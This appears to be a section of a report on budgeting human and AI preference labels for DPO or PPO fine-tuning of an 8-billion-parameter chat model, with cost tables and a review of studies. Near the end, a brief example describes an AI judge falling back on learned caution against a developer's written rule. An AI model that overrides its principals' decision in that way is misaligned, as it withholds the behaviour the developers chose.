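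Repeated labels are easier to justify for test sets. Suppose one reward model picks the better response 90% of the time and another 80%. Against labels that are 73% accurate, they would score 68.4% and 63.8%, and a perfect model would score only 73%. Against the majority vote of three such labels, they would score about 75.7% and 69.3%. Repeated labels also let the team estimate the label noise, which it needs to interpret the scores. If the team only wants to know which model is better, a larger test set with single labels would work at least as well.

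The same calculation can compare labellers who charge different prices. The accuracies below are invented, and the calculation treats all mistakes as random.

| Labeller | Price | Accuracy | Value of one label | Value per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, everyday prompts | $1 | 73% | 0.21 | 21 |
| Crowd worker, specialist prompts | $1 | 55% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Trained annotator | $5 | 85% | 0.49 | 10 |
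| Expert | $20 | 95% | 0.81 | 4 |
| AI judge | $0.01 | 75% | 0.25 | 2,500 |

On everyday prompts, experts are not worth 20 times the price, even if they are nearly always right. They become better value when crowd workers are right less than about 60% of the time, which is plausible for questions about drug interactions or tax law. The last row shows why AI labels are tempting, but it doesn't account for the consistent biases discussed earlier.

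### A budget of $100,000

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune an existing chat model with about 8 billion parameters and has $100,000 for everything except salaries. It assumes the following:

- Labels cost $1, $5 or $20, including fees, and people have to choose a winner.
- The team discards 20% of the labels it buys.
- Each training pair has its own prompt and one label. Each test pair has three labels.
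- One DPO run takes 50 GPU-hours, and one PPO run takes 300, which is within the four- to eightfold range given earlier. The team needs ten runs of either kind.
- Prompts, response generation and AI judging for evaluation cost $1,000.

Published GPU prices vary widely. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) assumes $0.80 an hour for an A100, while *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives an Amazon price of $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, or about $4.10 per GPU. At $4 per GPU-hour, ten DPO runs cost $2,000 and ten PPO runs cost $12,000, including reward-model training, which should add little. That leaves $97,000 for labels in the direct pipeline and $87,000 in the reward-model pipeline.

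| Price and pipeline | Labels bought | Usable labels | Test pairs | Training pairs | Unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, direct | 97,000 | 77,600 | 1,000 | 74,600 | 0 |
| $1, reward model | 87,000 | 69,600 | 1,000 | 66,600 | 66,600 |
| $5, direct | 19,400 | 15,520 | 500 | 14,020 | 0 |
| $5, reward model | 17,400 | 13,920 | 500 | 12,420 | 12,420 |
| $20, direct | 4,850 | 3,880 | 200 | 3,280 | 0 |
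| $20, reward model | 4,350 | 3,480 | 200 | 2,880 | 2,880 |

As the price rises, the test set shrinks but takes a larger share of the budget, from about 4% at $1 to 15% at $20. With 200 pairs, a measured score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too large to detect most of the improvements described in earlier sections. The team should therefore use its human test labels mainly to check an AI judge, then use the judge to compare policies on a few thousand prompts.

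The pool of unlabelled prompts follows InstructGPT's ratio of roughly one to one. Adding more prompts costs little apart from compute. At the expert price, more prompts would probably help little, because a reward model trained on fewer than 3,000 pairs is likely to limit the results more than the number of prompts does.

#### Which pipeline to choose

A team can buy 12% to 14% more training pairs with the direct pipeline, depending on the price per label. By the earlier rough estimate, DPO needs 40% to 220% more pairs to match PPO, so the reward-model pipeline is the better choice at every price. When the total budget is fixed, a higher label price hardly affects the choice, because it reduces the number of pairs in both pipelines by almost the same proportion. The price matters when a team has to reach a fixed quality, because a higher price makes the extra pairs DPO needs more expensive.

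Engineering time can reverse the choice. If DPO needs 1.4 times as many pairs as PPO, PPO is worthwhile only if its total extra cost stays below about $25,000. Compute accounts for $10,000 of that. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and the salary comes out of the same budget, one extra month of work on PPO uses up the rest. If DPO needs 3.2 times as many pairs, PPO can take three months or more of extra work and still cost less overall. A team that has never run PPO should probably start with DPO, while one with a working PPO system has good reason to use it.

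Cheaper GPUs would also favour PPO, but only slightly. At $0.80 an hour, the difference in compute cost falls from $10,000 to $2,000. A higher discard rate hurts both pipelines about equally, although at the expert price it adds to the risk that the reward model's smaller dataset will be too small.

#### What to do in a second round

The team should spend the labelling budget in stages, because the first policy's mistakes show which labels would be most useful. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that putting more of the budget into earlier rounds worked better, as did choosing pairs whose predicted rewards were close. Its labels came from a model, so there were no annotators to train. For human labelling, Lambert's account suggests starting with a small calibration batch. A reasonable schedule would spend about 5% on calibration, 60% on the main round and 35% on a second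 round.

In the second round, people should compare the new policy's responses, for the reasons given earlier. The best use of the money depends on the price:

- **At $1**, the team already has tens of thousands of pairs, and more of the same would bring diminishing returns. The second round's money, about $30,000, could instead buy 6,000 labels at $5 for the tasks on which crowd workers disagree most.
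- **At $5**, a second round of 4,000 to 5,000 training pairs is large enough to correct specific weaknesses, such as poor coding or excessive length. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' annotators, the two rounds together would take between six and ten weeks.
- **At $20**, splitting the labels would leave the reward-model pipeline with fewer than 2,000 training pairs in the main round, which is about the level below which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing. The team should start from an existing reward model or spend nearly all of its labels in the first round.

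The team may not need to pay the expert price for every prompt. If a fifth of the prompts are medical and the rest are everyday requests, sending the medical ones to doctors at $20 and the rest to crowd workers at $1 lowers the average price to $4.80.

### Whether AI labels make the human cost marginal

One could argue from these figures that a team should buy almost no human labels. At one cent per pair, $1,000 buys 100,000 AI labels, more than the whole $100,000 budget buys from crowd workers.

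Banerjee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view, because they compared human and AI data at equal cost. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first on the chosen responses and then with DPO. The AI data came from an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 32-billion-parameter judge. AI data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget from $100 to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, human data from HelpSteer3 beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but human data never caught up with AI data on summaries.

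The comparison favours AI data. The base models had to learn both how to hold a conversation and which responses people prefer, from only the 769 human examples that $1,000 bought. A team that starts with a good chat model needs labels only for preferences. Another AI model judged the results, so the tests may favour responses that fit the models' shared preferences.

The price for human labels is also too low for HelpSteer3, the dataset that did best. Each of its pairs needed three to five annotators, so at $1.30 a label a pair would cost $3.90 to $6.50, and the 10,000 pairs would cost $39,000 to $65,000. That makes the case for AI data stronger than it is on the paper's own figures.

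AI data also stopped helping early, with most of the gain coming within the first few hundred dollars. For one model, Olmo 3, the helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Human data was still improving results at $13,000. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias, and extra labels do not reduce bias.

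*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports a more favourable result for AI labels. Reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people on 74.2% of held-out summary pairs, compared with 79.3% for reward models trained on human labels. Yet people had no preference between summaries from the final policies trained with each kind of label. This result covers one simple task, where a good summary is easy to define and the AI judge had detailed instructions.

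Simply mixing human and AI labels has not worked well so far. Adding AI labels to human ones gave no improvement in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two sources in several ways, and the average result never beat the better source alone. Routing the hard pairs to people is more promising, but *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that tests of one such method, HyPER, covered only reward models and best-of-N selection, not policy training.

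A team that trains only on AI labels still needs human labels to check the AI judge's accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge on 50 comparisons per task, which is too few to distinguish 70% agreement from 80% reliably. With 500 pairs, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Three labels per pair would cost $1,500 from crowd workers and $30,000 from experts, so validation alone can be a large expense in a specialist field.

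People do not always have the advantage when labelling requires expertise. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

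The original labels came from people who could use AI tools, so they may favour the combined methods. Still, AI judges were furthest behind on subjective pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that on mathematics and code they were often more reliable than annotators without the right background. In a specialist field, the choice is therefore between AI judges and experts, since crowd workers may be worse than either. HelpSteer3's developers note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models.

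Human labels are hardest to replace when a developer wants behaviour that existing models don't already show. Suppose a health service decides that its assistant should stop recommending a doctor's visit for minor complaints. An AI judge can apply a written rule, but the rule won't cover every case, and in the rest the judge may default to the caution it learned in training. A few hundred labels from the people who made the decision would show where this happens, and the team could add the corrected cases to the judge's instructions.

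Liu and colleagues suggest splitting a $50,000 reward model budget between 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01. The human and AI labels would cost $25,000 each, leaving nothing for the filtered pairs. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 AI labels and a million filtered pairs. Human labels would then make up less than 4% of the data and half of the cost.
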